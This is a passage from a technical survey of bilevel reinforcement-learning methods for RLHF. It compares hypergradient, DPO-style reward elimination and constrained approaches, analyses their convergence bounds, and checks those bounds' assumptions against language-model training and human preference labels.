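W and U also have one component for every reward parameter. Learning them is manageable for a reward with a few thousand parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model would need functions with 7 billion outputs. The one-response case avoids this because W is then the reward gradient and U is its average. In longer problems, sampled continuations can replace the learned functions.

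Saxena and colleagues compare their closed-form method with the penalty algorithm from *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The penalty algorithm's gradient has an approximation error proportional to 1/λ, but its squared sampling error grows as λ² for a given batch size. Halving the approximation error therefore takes four times as many samples at the same noise level. The closed-form method avoids this trade-off, which gives it a better bound on the number of samples. However, if the policy class is too limited, the method can have an error that more sampling cannot remove.

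The algorithm never computes a Hessian, but its proof assumes that, at each reward the algorithm visits, the inner objective has an invertible Hessian at some optimal policy. The proof also assumes that the inner problem satisfies the PL condition. The Hessian assumption is weaker than requiring a single optimal policy, since it allows several separate optima. The softmax redundancy described above still violates it, because every optimum lies on a continuous line of equivalent ones.

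### Removing the reward model

For a language model with one response per prompt, the inner problem can disappear altogether. The policy maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

subject to its probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so its derivative in π(a) must be the same for every response:

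r(a) − τ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − τ = constant.

Subtracting this equation for response b from the one for response a removes the constants and leaves the identity behind DPO:

r(a) − r(b) = τ [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))].

We write h_y(a,b) for the right-hand side. Suppose the reference gives two responses probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the trained policy gives them 60% and 40%. At τ = 1, that policy is optimal for a reward gap of log 3 + log 2 = 1.79 in favour of the first response. With a uniform reference, the same policy would imply a gap of only 0.41.

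With h_y in place of the reward difference, the comparison loss on a fixed dataset becomes the DPO loss. Ding and colleagues make the same substitution in the bilevel problem. The result, SAIL, is a problem in the policy parameters alone:

minimise over y: E[−log σ(h_y(winner, loser))], with both responses drawn from π_y.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The separate reward model is gone, and so is the constraint, because each policy is automatically optimal for the reward it implies. The parameters y still appear in two places, the predictions and the distribution of pairs. With ℓ_y for the loss on one pair, the gradient is

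E[∇_y ℓ_y] + E[ℓ_y(a,b) · (∇_y log π_y(a) + ∇_y log π_y(b))].

The expectation on the left is DPO's gradient, evaluated on the current pairs. The one on the right is what on-policy sampling adds, and it has the same form as the policy gradient of f in the penalty algorithm. (Ding and colleagues print the winner's log-probability twice in this term, where one of the two should be the loser's.)

Because the substitution is exact, it keeps the distortion of the nested problem. In the two-response problem, DPO's gradient alone is zero at the true gap of 3, where the policy gives the better response 95.3% of the time. The added term moves the policy towards the exact solution at a gap of 1.16, where the full gradient is zero and the policy gives the better response 76.1% of the time. With the added term multiplied by 0.2, the gradient is zero at a gap of 2.0 and the rate is 88.1%. With a multiplier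 of 0.3, the gap is 1.78 and the rate is 85.6%. Ding and colleagues got their best results with these same coefficients, but they took most of their pairs from a fixed dataset, which would weaken the effect.

SAIL can also label its own pairs, drawing each label partly from preferences estimated on an initial dataset and partly from the probability σ(h_y) that the policy implies. The gradient then gains another term, because changing the policy also changes the labels. Labels from the policy alone can't show which response people prefer, so that information has to come entirely from the original human comparisons. In the two-response problem with only policy labels, a gap of d and a gap of −d have exactly the same loss.

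The elimination depends on the structure of the inner problem:

- In a task with several steps and random transitions, the log-probabilities reveal Q⋆ − V⋆, which combines the current reward with later ones, so the identity no longer gives the reward of a single action.
- Every reward must be allowed. If the designer wants a reward built from a few features that people can inspect, most policies imply rewards outside that set, and the single-level problem is no longer equivalent to the nested one.
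- The policy must be flexible enough. The one-parameter policy above can express only equal gaps on its two prompts, so it could never represent rewards of 3 and 1.

### Adding constraints on the policy

Developers may want a limit on harmful responses as well as a high reward. Subtracting a fixed harm penalty from the reward doesn't guarantee such a limit. Suppose the better of two responses is also riskier, and a rule allows it at most 90% of the time. With a reward gap of 3, a uniform reference and τ = 1, a penalty of 0.80 on that response lowers its probability from 95.3% to 90%. If the learned gap later rises to 4, the same penalty lets the probability reach 96.1%, so the penalty has to change with the reward to keep the limit.

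Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, put the constraint in the inner problem. The policy maximises its return under r_x while keeping a second return, computed from a learned constraint signal, at or above zero. In RLHF, the upper level would fit both the reward and a safety-cost model to human judgements of the constrained policy's behaviour.

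Constraints make the hypergradient harder to define. In the example, the best probability rises with the reward gap until the gap reaches 2.20 and then stays at 90%. There, the slope drops from 0.09 to 0, so there is no single derivative. Without regularisation, the best probability jumps from 0% to 90% as the gap passes zero. Large problems can also have several constrained optima.

Saxena and Aggarwal therefore fix a randomised training algorithm for the inner problem and define the upper-level objective as the expected loss of the policy it returns, instead of differentiating the optimum. This expectation exists even when the best policy is not unique. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a multiplier, which acts as the charge in the example and rises while the policy violates the constraint.

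To differentiate this objective, they randomise the rewards. If every reward lies between −R and R, each reward r that training would receive becomes either +2R or −2R, with

P(+2R) = 1/2 + r/(4R).

For R = 5 and r = 3, training receives +10 with probability 65% and −10 with probability 35%, which still averages 3. The method randomises the constraint signals in the same way. The upper-level parameters now affect training only through these probabilities. The outcomes of the random draws, together with the other random events of a run, fully determine the final policy.

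The gradient is then

E[∇_x f + (f − b) · S],

where f is the upper-level loss at the returned policy, b is the loss at the policy that training started from, and S is the sum over all coin flips of the gradient of the log-probability of the observed outcome. In the example, an outcome of +10 contributes ∇_x r/13 and an outcome of −10 contributes −∇_x r/7. When a run ends with a lower loss than it started with, the update makes that run's coin flips more likely. This is the logic of a policy gradient, with an entire training run as the action.

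The method needs no Hessian and no derivatives through the training steps, but its estimates are very noisy. A reward of 3 is replaced by either +10 or −10, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the average squared size of S grows with the number of flips in the run. Each upper-level step also requires a full inner training run. The bound on environment interactions grows as ε⁻⁸ when both levels aim for accuracy ε, which makes the method as it stands infeasible for large language models.

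Its conditions are also demanding. Every setting of the upper-level parameters must leave some policy that satisfies the constraint with a fixed margin. The policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter direction changes the action probabilities, must not come close to being singular. An uncorrected softmax fails this requirement, as it does the Hessian one. The constraint is also guaranteed only on average over training runs, so some runs may return a policy that violates it.

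Changing the target has some merit in itself, because a deployed policy comes from a training run and never from an exact optimum. But the objective now depends on the inner algorithm's settings, so changing the learning rate or number of steps can change which reward is best.

### What each route needs

For one-response language-model training, removing the reward model takes the least memory. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, as assumed earlier, and 2 bytes per frozen one, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference copy take 126 GB. The closed-form hypergradient also requires a trained reward model of the same size, which raises the total to 238 GB, and a penalty method with a second trained policy needs 350 GB. The closed-form hypergradient suits designers who want to keep an explicit reward and have a flexible policy. The penalty is easier to justify when the task has many steps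 and parameter sharing limits what the policy can represent.

| Route | Second derivatives | Inner solve | Closed form | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value penalty | No | Yes, or one step per round in the single-loop version | No | Yes |
| Differentiating through the optimum (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Yes, with a linear system to solve | Yes | No | No |
| Boltzmann-policy hypergradient (Yang and colleagues; Thoma and colleagues; Saxena and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, for the best policy | No |
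| Removing the reward model (Ding and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, for the reward | No, only a frozen reference |
| Constrained method (Saxena and Aggarwal) | No | Yes, a full training run per upper-level step | No | No |

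## Reading the convergence theorems

Most of the algorithms described so far come with a theorem that bounds the work needed to reach a nearly stationary point. Each bound reduces to a power of 1/ε, but these powers are hard to compare because some bounds count updates and others count samples, they apply to different objectives, and not all papers measure accuracy in the same way. This section starts with PBRL's theorem because its proof is short and its constants are explicit.

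### What PBRL's theorem bounds

Write z_k for the pair (x, y) at round k. Shen and colleagues prove that after K rounds

(1/K) Σ ‖G(z_k)‖² ≤ 16 · [F_λ(z_1) − inf f] / (αK) + ε_in,

as long as the step size α respects the earlier limit of 1/(L_f + λL_p), where L_f and L_p are the smoothness constants of f and p. Here inf f is the lowest value f can take, and ε_in is the error allowed to the inner solver.

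G is the projected gradient. Its size is the distance moved in an exact gradient step, after projection back into the allowed range, divided by the step size α. When the step stays within that range, G is the ordinary gradient. Suppose y is a probability, the gradient is −3 and α is 0.1. From y = 0.5 the step reaches 0.8, so G has size 3. From y = 0.9 the projection stops the step at 1, so G has size 1. At y = 1, G is zero because no permitted move lowers the loss, although the ordinary gradient is still −3.

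The left-hand side is the average squared gradient norm over all rounds. If that average is 0.01, at least one round has a value of 0.01 or less, and at least half have 0.02 or less. The final round, which people usually keep, has no such guarantee. A round picked uniformly at random matches the average in expectation, but finding the best round requires estimating the gradient at many of them.

### The descent argument

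The proof shows that a round with a large gradient must lower F_λ by a corresponding amount. F_λ can't fall below inf f, so the gradient can't stay large for long.

Let L = L_f + λL_p. Since the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a step Δ satisfies

F_λ(z + Δ) ≤ F_λ(z) + ⟨∇F_λ(z), Δ⟩ + (L/2)‖Δ‖².

For one variable with a gradient of 1 and L = 201, a step of length α lowers the first-order estimate by α, while curvature can add back at most 100.5α². The net fall is therefore at least α/2 at α = 1/201, but the guaranteed fall is zero at twice that step size. This inequality limits the step size, which is why a large λ forces small steps.

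The inner solver makes an error e_k in the penalty's gradient, which the algorithm multiplies by λ. The proof offsets part of this error against the progress of the step, leaving

‖z_{k+1} − z_k‖² / (4α) ≤ F_λ(z_k) − F_λ(z_{k+1}) + αλ²‖e_k‖².

When we add these inequalities over K rounds, the intermediate values of F_λ cancel, leaving F_λ(z_1) − F_λ(z_{K+1}). This difference is at most F_λ(z_1) − inf f because the penalty is never negative. Dividing by αK gives the first term of the bound, and the second comes from the assumption on the inner solver.

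The last line of the printed proof wrongly replaces the step the algorithm actually took, which appears in the inner-solver assumption, with the exact step that defines G. The theorem still holds because the inequality above also bounds the actual steps. That inequality gives a bound of the same form, with constants of 10.5 and 0.625 in place of 16 and 1.

Nothing in this argument requires F_λ to be convex. Nothing in it distinguishes a good stationary point from a bad one either.

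### Putting numbers in

Suppose the two smoothness constants and the starting gap F_λ(z_1) − inf f all equal 1, the target is 0.01, and the inner solver is perfect. The bound then gives 16 × 201/0.01 = 321,600 rounds at λ = 200 and 17,600 at λ = 10, and each round needs its own inner solve.

Allowing half of the target for inner-solver error doubles these figures to 643,200 rounds at λ = 200 and 35,200 at λ = 10. In the two-response problem, mirror descent started from the uniform policy then needs about 11 and 7 updates per round, respectively, or about 7.1 million and 246,000 inner updates in total.

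The starting gap can add a second factor of λ to the bound, because F_λ(z_1) includes λp(z_1). If training starts with a reward gap of 3 and a 50/50 policy, the penalty is 0.855. At λ = 200, the starting gap is then 171, and the bound rises from 321,600 rounds to 55 million. Starting from the reference policy and a reward model that scores every response equally avoids this, because the reference policy is optimal for that reward. The penalty is then zero, and the comparison loss starts at 0.693 whatever λ is.

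A smoothness constant of 1 is also optimistic for tasks with many steps. For a policy stored as a table, Shen and colleagues quote a constant of 2γ|A|/(1 − γ)³ for the return, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.99, that is about 4 million. Using it for L_p at λ = 200 raises the bound to 1.3 trillion rounds, and their formula for L_p gives a value at least twice as large. The 1/(1 − γ)³ factor does not apply to a model that gives one complete response per prompt, because nothing follows its first action.

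The toy problem from the first section shows how loose such a bound can be. At λ = 100 its constants are L_f = 2 and L_p = 10, so the largest permitted step size is 1/1,002. Starting at x = 5 and y = 10, where alternation stopped, the gap is 100 and the theorem guarantees an average squared gradient of 0.01 after 160 million rounds. The actual average falls to 0.01 after about 8 million rounds, and it takes that long only because it includes the large gradients from the start. The squared gradient itself drops below 0.01 after about 2,600 rounds and stays there.

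A worst-case bound must hold for every function with the same constants, including functions much harder to optimise than this one. It establishes that the method converges and shows how the required computation can grow with λ and 1/ε, but it predicts training time poorly.

### Putting the results on one scale

Some papers define ε as the size of the gradient and others as its square, so a bound of ε⁻⁶ under the first definition equals ε⁻³ under the second. For a gradient of size 0.1, whose square is 0.01, both give 10⁶.

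Gaur, Singh and colleagues' *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of ε⁻³ samples for a penalty method with continuous states and actions. It also applies the analysis to ordinary bilevel problems and presents the result as an improvement on the ε⁻⁶ of Chen, Xu and Zhang's *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2024). But Zeng and colleagues, who use the squared gradient throughout their comparison, list that earlier work at ε⁻³. Defining ε as a bound on the squared gradient norm instead of the norm halves the exponent, so the claimed improvement seems to come from the definition. The result for reinforcement learning is a separate contribution, because gradient estimates there are biased and the earlier analysis assumed unbiased ones.

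The next table uses the squared gradient and leaves out constants and logarithms. The figure for Saxena and Aggarwal's constrained method assumes the same target accuracy at both levels, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Method | What the bound counts | Growth | At ε = 0.01 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL (Shen and colleagues) | Outer rounds | λε⁻¹ | 100λ | Penalised objective F_λ |
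| A-PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Outer rounds | ε⁻¹ | 10² | Nested loss |
| Penalty method with two inner solves (Gaur and colleagues) | Samples | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ | Nested loss, up to a fixed error |
| Single loop, fixed τ (Zeng and colleagues) | Samples | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ | Nested loss with regularisation |
| Single loop, decaying τ (Zeng and colleagues) | Samples | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | Nested loss without regularisation |
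| Closed-form hypergradient (Saxena and colleagues) | Samples | ε⁻² | 10⁴ | Nested loss, up to a fixed error |
| Constrained method (Saxena and Aggarwal) | Samples | ε⁻⁸ | 10¹⁶ | Expected loss after a randomised training run |

The two theorems with the smallest exponents do not bound the number of samples. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their O(1/T) result as a sample complexity in the abstract, but T is the number of outer rounds, and the analysis assumes exact gradients and Hessians. Later rounds also require more computation. The bound contains the sum of a geometric series, which suggests that round t runs about t inner steps. A hundred rounds would then contain about 5,000 policy updates, and the total would grow as ε⁻².

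Papers that list PBRL as needing on the order of ε⁻¹ rounds treat λ as a constant. If the policy's permitted shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, the lemmas for global solutions require λ to grow as 1/ε for the value penalty and as 1/√ε for the Bellman penalty. The number of rounds then grows as ε⁻² and ε⁻¹·⁵, respectively.

### What buys each improvement

Gaur and colleagues' algorithm needs only about 1/ε reward updates, with no factor of λ. In each round it solves for two policies, one that maximises the return and one that maximises the return minus f/λ, and then updates the reward. PBRL updates the reward and policy together, so its step size is limited by the largest curvature of F_λ. In the toy problem at λ = 100, that curvature is 1,002. Minimising over y first leaves a function of x alone with a curvature of 9.9, which allows steps about a hundred times as long.

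Sampling then becomes the main burden. Up to constants, their settings for ε = 0.01 are λ = 10 and 100 reward updates with batches of 10,000, which gives the 10⁶ samples in the table. The batches are this large because λ multiplies the sampling noise. Saxena and colleagues avoid this multiplication, so they need batches of only 100 and 10⁴ samples in total.

The O-notation omits the factor 1/τ in their gradient because τ stays fixed as ε shrinks. At τ = 0.1, this factor multiplies the squared noise by 100, as λ = 10 does in the penalty method. The penalty method's constants probably also get worse as τ falls, so this does not reverse the ranking, but we can't tell from the exponents alone which method is more efficient at a given accuracy.

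The logarithmic factors also affect the number of environment steps. Saxena and colleagues set the length of each sampled path to a multiple of log(1/ε)/log(1/γ), which is 458 at ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With paths of 458 steps and about five inner updates per round, the 10⁴ in the table becomes about 23 million environment steps. Their bound also includes an error from the limited policy class and a fixed error from imperfect value estimates. Gaur and colleagues' bound includes the value-estimate error too.

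Gaur and colleagues' algorithm also differs from their proof in how it updates the policy. The algorithm rescales every policy step to a fixed length, while the lemma behind the bound covers ordinary gradient steps, which shrink near the optimum. For example, if a policy has one parameter and every step has length 0.1, at least one of any two successive parameter values is 0.05 or more from the optimum.

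For the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues, the step-size schedules determine how the number of rounds grows with the required accuracy ε. The bound after K rounds is roughly inversely proportional to the sum of the reward's step sizes. With a fixed τ, the step sizes shrink as k^(−2/3) and their sum grows as K^(1/3), so reaching accuracy ε takes about ε⁻³ rounds. With a decaying τ, they shrink as k^(−9/10) and their sum grows only as K^(1/10), so it takes about ε⁻¹⁰ rounds.

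At a million samples per second, 10²⁰ samples would take about three million years. The result still has theoretical value. Zeng and colleagues believe their algorithm is the first with a proof of convergence for the unregularised problem. The ε⁻³ result is the relevant one for RLHF, where the KL penalty is usually part of the goal.

### The disputed PL condition

According to their abstract, Saxena and colleagues remove Gaur and colleagues' assumption that the upper-level objective satisfies the PL condition. That assumption would be very strong because it would make every stationary reward globally optimal. A convergence theorem would then guarantee the best possible solution of the nested problem.

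Gaur and colleagues assume a weaker condition, which applies to the return minus f/λ as a function of the policy parameters, with the reward held fixed, and must hold for every sufficiently large λ. The condition therefore involves the upper-level loss but does not restrict how that loss varies with the reward once the policy has adapted. Saxena and colleagues correctly describe it in the body of their paper as a condition on an auxiliary objective that combines the two levels.

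The PL condition is most restrictive when several policies are equally good. In the earlier example with rewards of 3, 3 and 0 and no regularisation, mixtures of the two best responses differ only in f/λ, so the condition requires f to have no poor stationary point along the line between those responses, however large λ is. If each reward has a single best policy and the return curves down in every direction around it, subtracting a small multiple of a smooth f disturbs the condition much less.

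Saxena and colleagues make the two assumptions described earlier, the PL condition for the return and an invertible Hessian at some optimal policy. The Hessian assumption alone allows several separate optima, but the two together imply a single optimum if the policy parameters can take any value. An invertible Hessian makes the optimum an isolated peak, so a second optimum would force the gradient to vanish at some point where the return is below its maximum, which the PL condition forbids. Their proof also uses a growth condition that they define only for functions with a unique minimiser. Removing the condition on the combined objective is an improvement, but the claim to have removed the uniqueness assumption looks doubtful.

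### Bounds that hold at any time

Zeng and colleagues call their guarantee "anytime valid", meaning that its error bound keeps falling as long as the algorithm runs and the user doesn't have to choose a target accuracy in advance. Methods with an inner loop usually require that choice.

With ε_in = 0.01 and the earlier settings at λ = 200, PBRL's bound is 0.02 after 321,600 rounds and 0.011 after ten times as many, and it never goes below 0.01. The single-loop bound has no such lower limit, but halving it takes 8 times as many samples with a fixed τ and 1,024 times as many with a decaying τ.

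In practice, the single loop mainly saves the user from managing restarts. A nested method can restart repeatedly from its latest point, halving the target ε each time. If the computation required grows as ε⁻³, each stage takes eight times as much as the one before, so all the earlier stages together add at most a seventh to the computation for the last.

### What happens without structure

All these theorems assume some structure in the inner problem, and hardness results show that some assumption is necessary. If the inner loss is constant, for example, every y is an inner solution, so finding the best value of f at a single x means minimising f over all y, which can be intractable when f is not convex.

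A less artificial case is min–max optimisation, in which the inner problem maximises the same function that the outer problem minimises. Gaur and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis to argue that even this special case is intractable without further assumptions. Chen, Xu and Zhang show that if the inner loss is convex but not strongly convex, a broad class of first-order methods can fail to find a stationary point of the upper-level objective in any reasonable time. Where the inner loss is flat, its gradient gives no information about which of the many inner solutions is best for f.

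Chen, Xu and Zhang's positive result, like Kwon and colleagues' work on non-convex penalty methods, therefore relies on a PL-type condition. According to Gaur and colleagues, this condition makes the penalised objective differentiable once the policy has adapted, which gradient descent requires. Their table lists Kwon and colleagues' sample bound as ε⁻⁷, which would become ε⁻³·⁵ under the same change of units.

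In reinforcement learning with a tabular policy, a positive τ provides much of the missing structure because it gives each reward a single best policy. The hardness results do not rule out efficient methods for this case, but they are a reason to doubt any theorem that assumes no such condition.

### Questions to put to a theorem

The PBRL theorem guarantees only approximate stationary points of F_λ at a fixed λ, whereas the lemma connecting F_λ to the relaxed nested problem covers local minima. The bound on the policy's shortfall still applies because it uses only the first-order condition. For a tabular policy, a nearly stationary point of F_λ with a large enough λ therefore has a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward at that point. This reasoning doesn't show that the reward itself is locally optimal.

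A theorem may measure accuracy by the gradient or its square, and by an average or a final value. The result also depends on the units of the parameters, so an accuracy of 0.01 has no fixed meaning across models. If a reward weight is stored in units ten times smaller, its numerical value is ten times as large and the model is unchanged, but the gradient in that weight is ten times smaller and its square a hundred times smaller.

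A point can satisfy the bound even when its policy is poor. Suppose that in the two-response problem with τ = 1, the learned reward gap is −6, so the worse response has a much higher reward. The best policy for that reward gives the worse response 99.75% of the time. With the policy stored as log-odds, the squared gradient of F_λ at this point is about 0.0006 for every λ, well below a target of 0.01. The gradient is small because almost every pair contains two identical responses, so small changes to the reward or policy barely affect the loss. As noted earlier, gradient descent on the nested loss can move towards such points, and a run that ends at one has converged in the theorem's sense.

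Finally, it matters who or what supplies the samples. Environment steps may be easy to collect, but in RLHF every estimate of f's gradient needs people to compare outputs from the current policy. The algorithm of Gaur and colleagues uses that gradient in every inner update of one of its policies and once more in the reward update. With the settings above and five inner updates, it needs about 6 million comparisons at ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Saxena and colleagues train the inner policy on the learned reward alone and need labels only for the reward update, which takes about 10,000 comparisons by the same calculation. For scale, Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts.

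## Checking the assumptions against language-model training

The convergence theorems rest on assumptions about the task, the policy and the people who label the pairs. The table covers the assumptions about the task and the policy. It compares a neural network that writes text with a KL-penalised policy stored as a table of probabilities, which is close to the setting of most of the proofs.

| Assumption | Table of probabilities | Language model |
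|---|---|---|
| Training can start in every state | Holds if the designer arranges it | Fails for partial answers, holds for training prompts |
| Each reward has one best policy | Holds | Unknown |
| The policy class contains the best policy | Holds | A rough check on sampled responses is possible |
| The objective is smooth | Fails near zero probability | Plausible, with an unknown constant |
| The inner solver is accurate | Holds with enough updates | A check is possible only when τ is large |

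### Where training can start

Shen and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a starting distribution ρ that gives each state a positive probability. Zeng and colleagues assume the same, and also that the system can keep returning to every state under any policy. Capping the length of a text makes the number of states finite. But in the token version, training starts from a prompt and never from partway through an answer, so ρ gives those partial answers zero probability. A text also only grows, so the model can't return to an earlier prefix until a new episode begins.

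Even if a designer started episodes from random ten-token prefixes, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ of them, so the smallest starting probability would be at most 10⁻⁵⁰. With L = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 as before, the corrected gradient-dominance condition would then require λ to be about 10⁷⁹. The step size shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, so no computer could run the algorithm with λ this large.

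Treating a complete response as a single action removes this problem. The states are then the prompts, and training can start from any of them. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in their reinforcement-learning stage. The return also becomes a concave function of the table of probabilities, because no later state depends on the response. The first-order gain then bounds the shortfall directly, the factor (1 − γ) · min ρ drops out, and the condition requires a λ of only about 25,000. The differentiability result for the Bellman penalty normally requires every state to be reachable from every other, but Shen and colleagues waive this requirement when γ is zero. The guarantee covers only the prompts in the training set.

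### Small probabilities and flat gradients

The action space is now very large. There are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens, and no model stores a separate probability for each. A language model computes these probabilities from shared parameters through softmax functions. The return is not concave in those parameters, so the proofs rely on a PL condition.

Zeng and colleagues, citing a lemma by Mei and colleagues (2020), give the PL constant for a tabular softmax policy as on the order of ρ_min² · π_min², where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability and π_min is the smallest probability the policy gives any action. With 10⁵⁰ responses, π_min² is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To keep the constant away from zero, they need π_min to stay above a fixed value throughout training.

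The dependence comes from the vanishing slope described earlier. The softmax turns each response's logit into a probability. The derivative of the return with respect to that logit is the response's probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its regularised reward exceeds the average.

In a made-up case, the reference policy gives one response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores that response 3 and all others 0. Without regularisation, the reference policy falls almost 3 short of the best return, but its squared gradient is only about 10⁻¹¹. A KL penalty with τ = 1 leaves the gradient at the reference policy unchanged and cuts the shortfall to 0.000016, because the best policy under the penalty gives the rare response a probability of only 0.00002. The penalty therefore improves the ratio of squared gradient to shortfall by reducing the shortfall.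 At τ = 0.1, the shortfall rises to 1.62 and the gradient is still unchanged.

### One best policy, and a network that can express it

When the policy is a table of probabilities, any τ above zero gives each reward a single best policy. For the value penalty, Shen and colleagues need only the slightly weaker condition that all the best policies for a reward have the same gradient of the return in x. This condition can therefore hold even when many settings of a network's weights produce the same policy. But a network with limited flexibility can also have several different best policies.

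Suppose two prompts each have a better and a worse response with a reward gap of 3, the reference is uniform and τ = 1. Suppose also that the network's log-odds for the better response must add up to −4 across the two prompts. Log-odds of −2 on both give a total objective of 0.06. Log-odds of 3 and −7 give 1.67, with the network strongly favouring the better response on one prompt and the worse response on the other. By symmetry, −7 and 3 give the same total. The best policies therefore come in pairs, and the value penalty has a kink at this reward, so it has no gradient there.

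A slight change to either gap breaks the tie. This resembles the constrained problems that Jiang and colleagues studied, where such exceptions are rare but can't always be removed. They also show that a branch of local solutions to those problems can end abruptly as x changes. If something similar happened during training, the inner solver would have to find a different policy, and the loss could jump. We can't list the best policies of a large network, so we can't tell how often training reaches such points.

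Zeng and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the Hessian of the return in the policy parameters is invertible at every policy, with singular values above a fixed constant. A tabular softmax violates this because of the redundant direction described earlier, and removing that direction doesn't help. Eigenvalues change continuously, so under this assumption none can change sign. None is positive at the best policy, so all must be negative everywhere, which makes the return strongly concave. This is impossible because a strongly concave function falls without limit as the parameters grow, and the return is bounded.

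The proof as written depends on an assumption that fails for the policies it analyses, but it may be repairable. The assumption makes the upper-level loss differentiable, and for a tabular policy with τ above zero, the formula for the best policy already ensures this.

The bound from Saxena and colleagues includes two errors caused by a limited policy class, one in the log-probabilities and one in how these change with the reward. Both can be large. In the earlier example, where one parameter had to serve two prompts with gaps of 3 and 1, they are about 0.26 and 0.25, so aiming for an accuracy of 0.01 in the rest of the bound would achieve little.

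For a language model that gives one response per prompt, a rough check is available. The equation behind DPO implies that, at the exact best policy, the quantity

r(a) − τ log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

is the same for every response to a prompt. A developer can compute it for a few dozen sampled responses and look at the spread. In the one-parameter example it differs by 1 between the two responses to each prompt. A large spread can mean either that the network is too limited or that training stopped too early, and the check misses responses that the policy never samples.

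### Smoothness and the inner solver

The step size in PBRL's convergence theorem depends on a bound on curvature. The KL penalty has no such bound for a policy stored as probabilities, because its second derivative in a probability p is τ/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. At τ = 1 and p = 0.001, it is 1,000. Shen and colleagues give softmax policies as an example that meets their smoothness condition, but their lemma about local solutions requires a policy stored directly as probabilities. With a KL penalty, the theorem and the lemma therefore apply to different ways of storing the policy.

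Setting a minimum for every probability reconciles them, but a smaller minimum allows a larger curvature. A minimum of 10⁻⁶ allows a curvature of a million. With 10⁵⁰ responses, the minimum can be at most 10⁻⁵⁰ because the probabilities sum to one, so the curvature can reach at least 10⁵⁰.

A network built from smooth functions has bounded curvature on any bounded set of weights, so this assumption is plausible for many language models. Strictly speaking, activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, violate it. The worst-case constant is unknown and may be far from the actual curvature during training.

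The inner solver's accuracy is harder to check because it is measured against the optimal policy, which is unknown. With one response per prompt, the best achievable value is τ log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's responses. A developer could estimate Z by sampling and compare τ log Z with the solver's value.

For the rare response, this works at τ = 1, because missing it changes the estimate by only 0.00002. It fails at τ = 0.1. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the rare one, and the estimated best value is then 0 instead of 1.62, so a solver that never moved from the reference policy would appear optimal. More inner training doesn't reliably help either, because a policy-gradient method learns only from the responses it samples.

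### What the labels have to look like

The upper-level loss treats each label as a draw from a Bradley–Terry model with one set of scores for everyone. Rater errors can violate this assumption even when all raters have the same preferences. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the fitting step ignores it, true score gaps of 3 and 6 become learned gaps of 2.28 and 2.90. The ranking stays the same, but the reward model hardly distinguishes a large improvement from a very large one, which changes how far the policy moves under a KL penalty.

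Disagreement between raters, by contrast, can make the learned reward gap small even when every rater has a clear preference. Suppose 60% of raters favour response a by a gap of 2, and 40% favour response b by the same gap. Response a then wins 57.6% of comparisons overall, so the learned gap is 0.31. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the policy produces response a 57.6% of the time, close to the share of raters who favour it. At τ = 0.1 it produces response a 95.6% of the time, so the minority almost always receives the answer it likes less.

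Developers can test whether preferences fit a single scale by collecting many labels for each pair among three responses, a, b and c. If they fit, the log-odds of preferring a to c should equal the log-odds of preferring a to b plus the log-odds of preferring b to c. This test isn't possible with a dataset that has only one label per pair.

The formulas also assume that, for a given pair, the chance of each choice does not depend on the policy. This assumption would fail if raters became stricter as the answers they saw improved. The derivative of the upper-level loss would then need another term for the policy's effect on the labels. Relabelling a fixed set of pairs at intervals would reveal such a drift, but detecting small changes takes many labels. Distinguishing a preference of 70% from one of 65%, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 1,400 labels at each date.

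### Allowing for a biased preference source

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that the labels reflect the preferences that matter. They point out that annotators disagree, labelling standards drift, and stylistic features such as length can sway judgements. Their method assumes only that, for every pair, the ideal probability of each choice lies within some radius u of the probability in the training labels. It minimises the worst loss that any preference source in this range could produce.

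They build on SAIL, the method of Ding and colleagues that removes the reward model. On a single pair, the expected loss is a straight line in the probability that the first response wins, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. Moving that probability by u adds u times the difference between the losses for the two possible labels, and for the logistic loss this difference is exactly the reward gap that the policy implies. The worst-case objective is therefore

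SAIL loss + u · E|h_y(a,b)|,

where h_y is the implied reward gap from the earlier formula. No search over preference sources is needed.

On fixed pairs, the added term pulls each learned preference towards 50% by u, but never past 50%. If people choose the better response 95.3% of the time and u is 0.04, the policy learns a preference of 91.3%, a gap of 2.35 instead of 3. If people choose it 55% of the time and u is 0.075, the learned gap is zero, because the worst case includes people who prefer the other response.

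The proof requires u to be smaller than the share of people who choose the less popular response, on every pair. If no reward gap exceeds 3, u can be up to 0.047. If 99.9% of people agree on even one pair, u is limited to 0.001 for all pairs. The method is meant for substantial bias, but the proof doesn't cover such bias in datasets with any near-unanimous choice.

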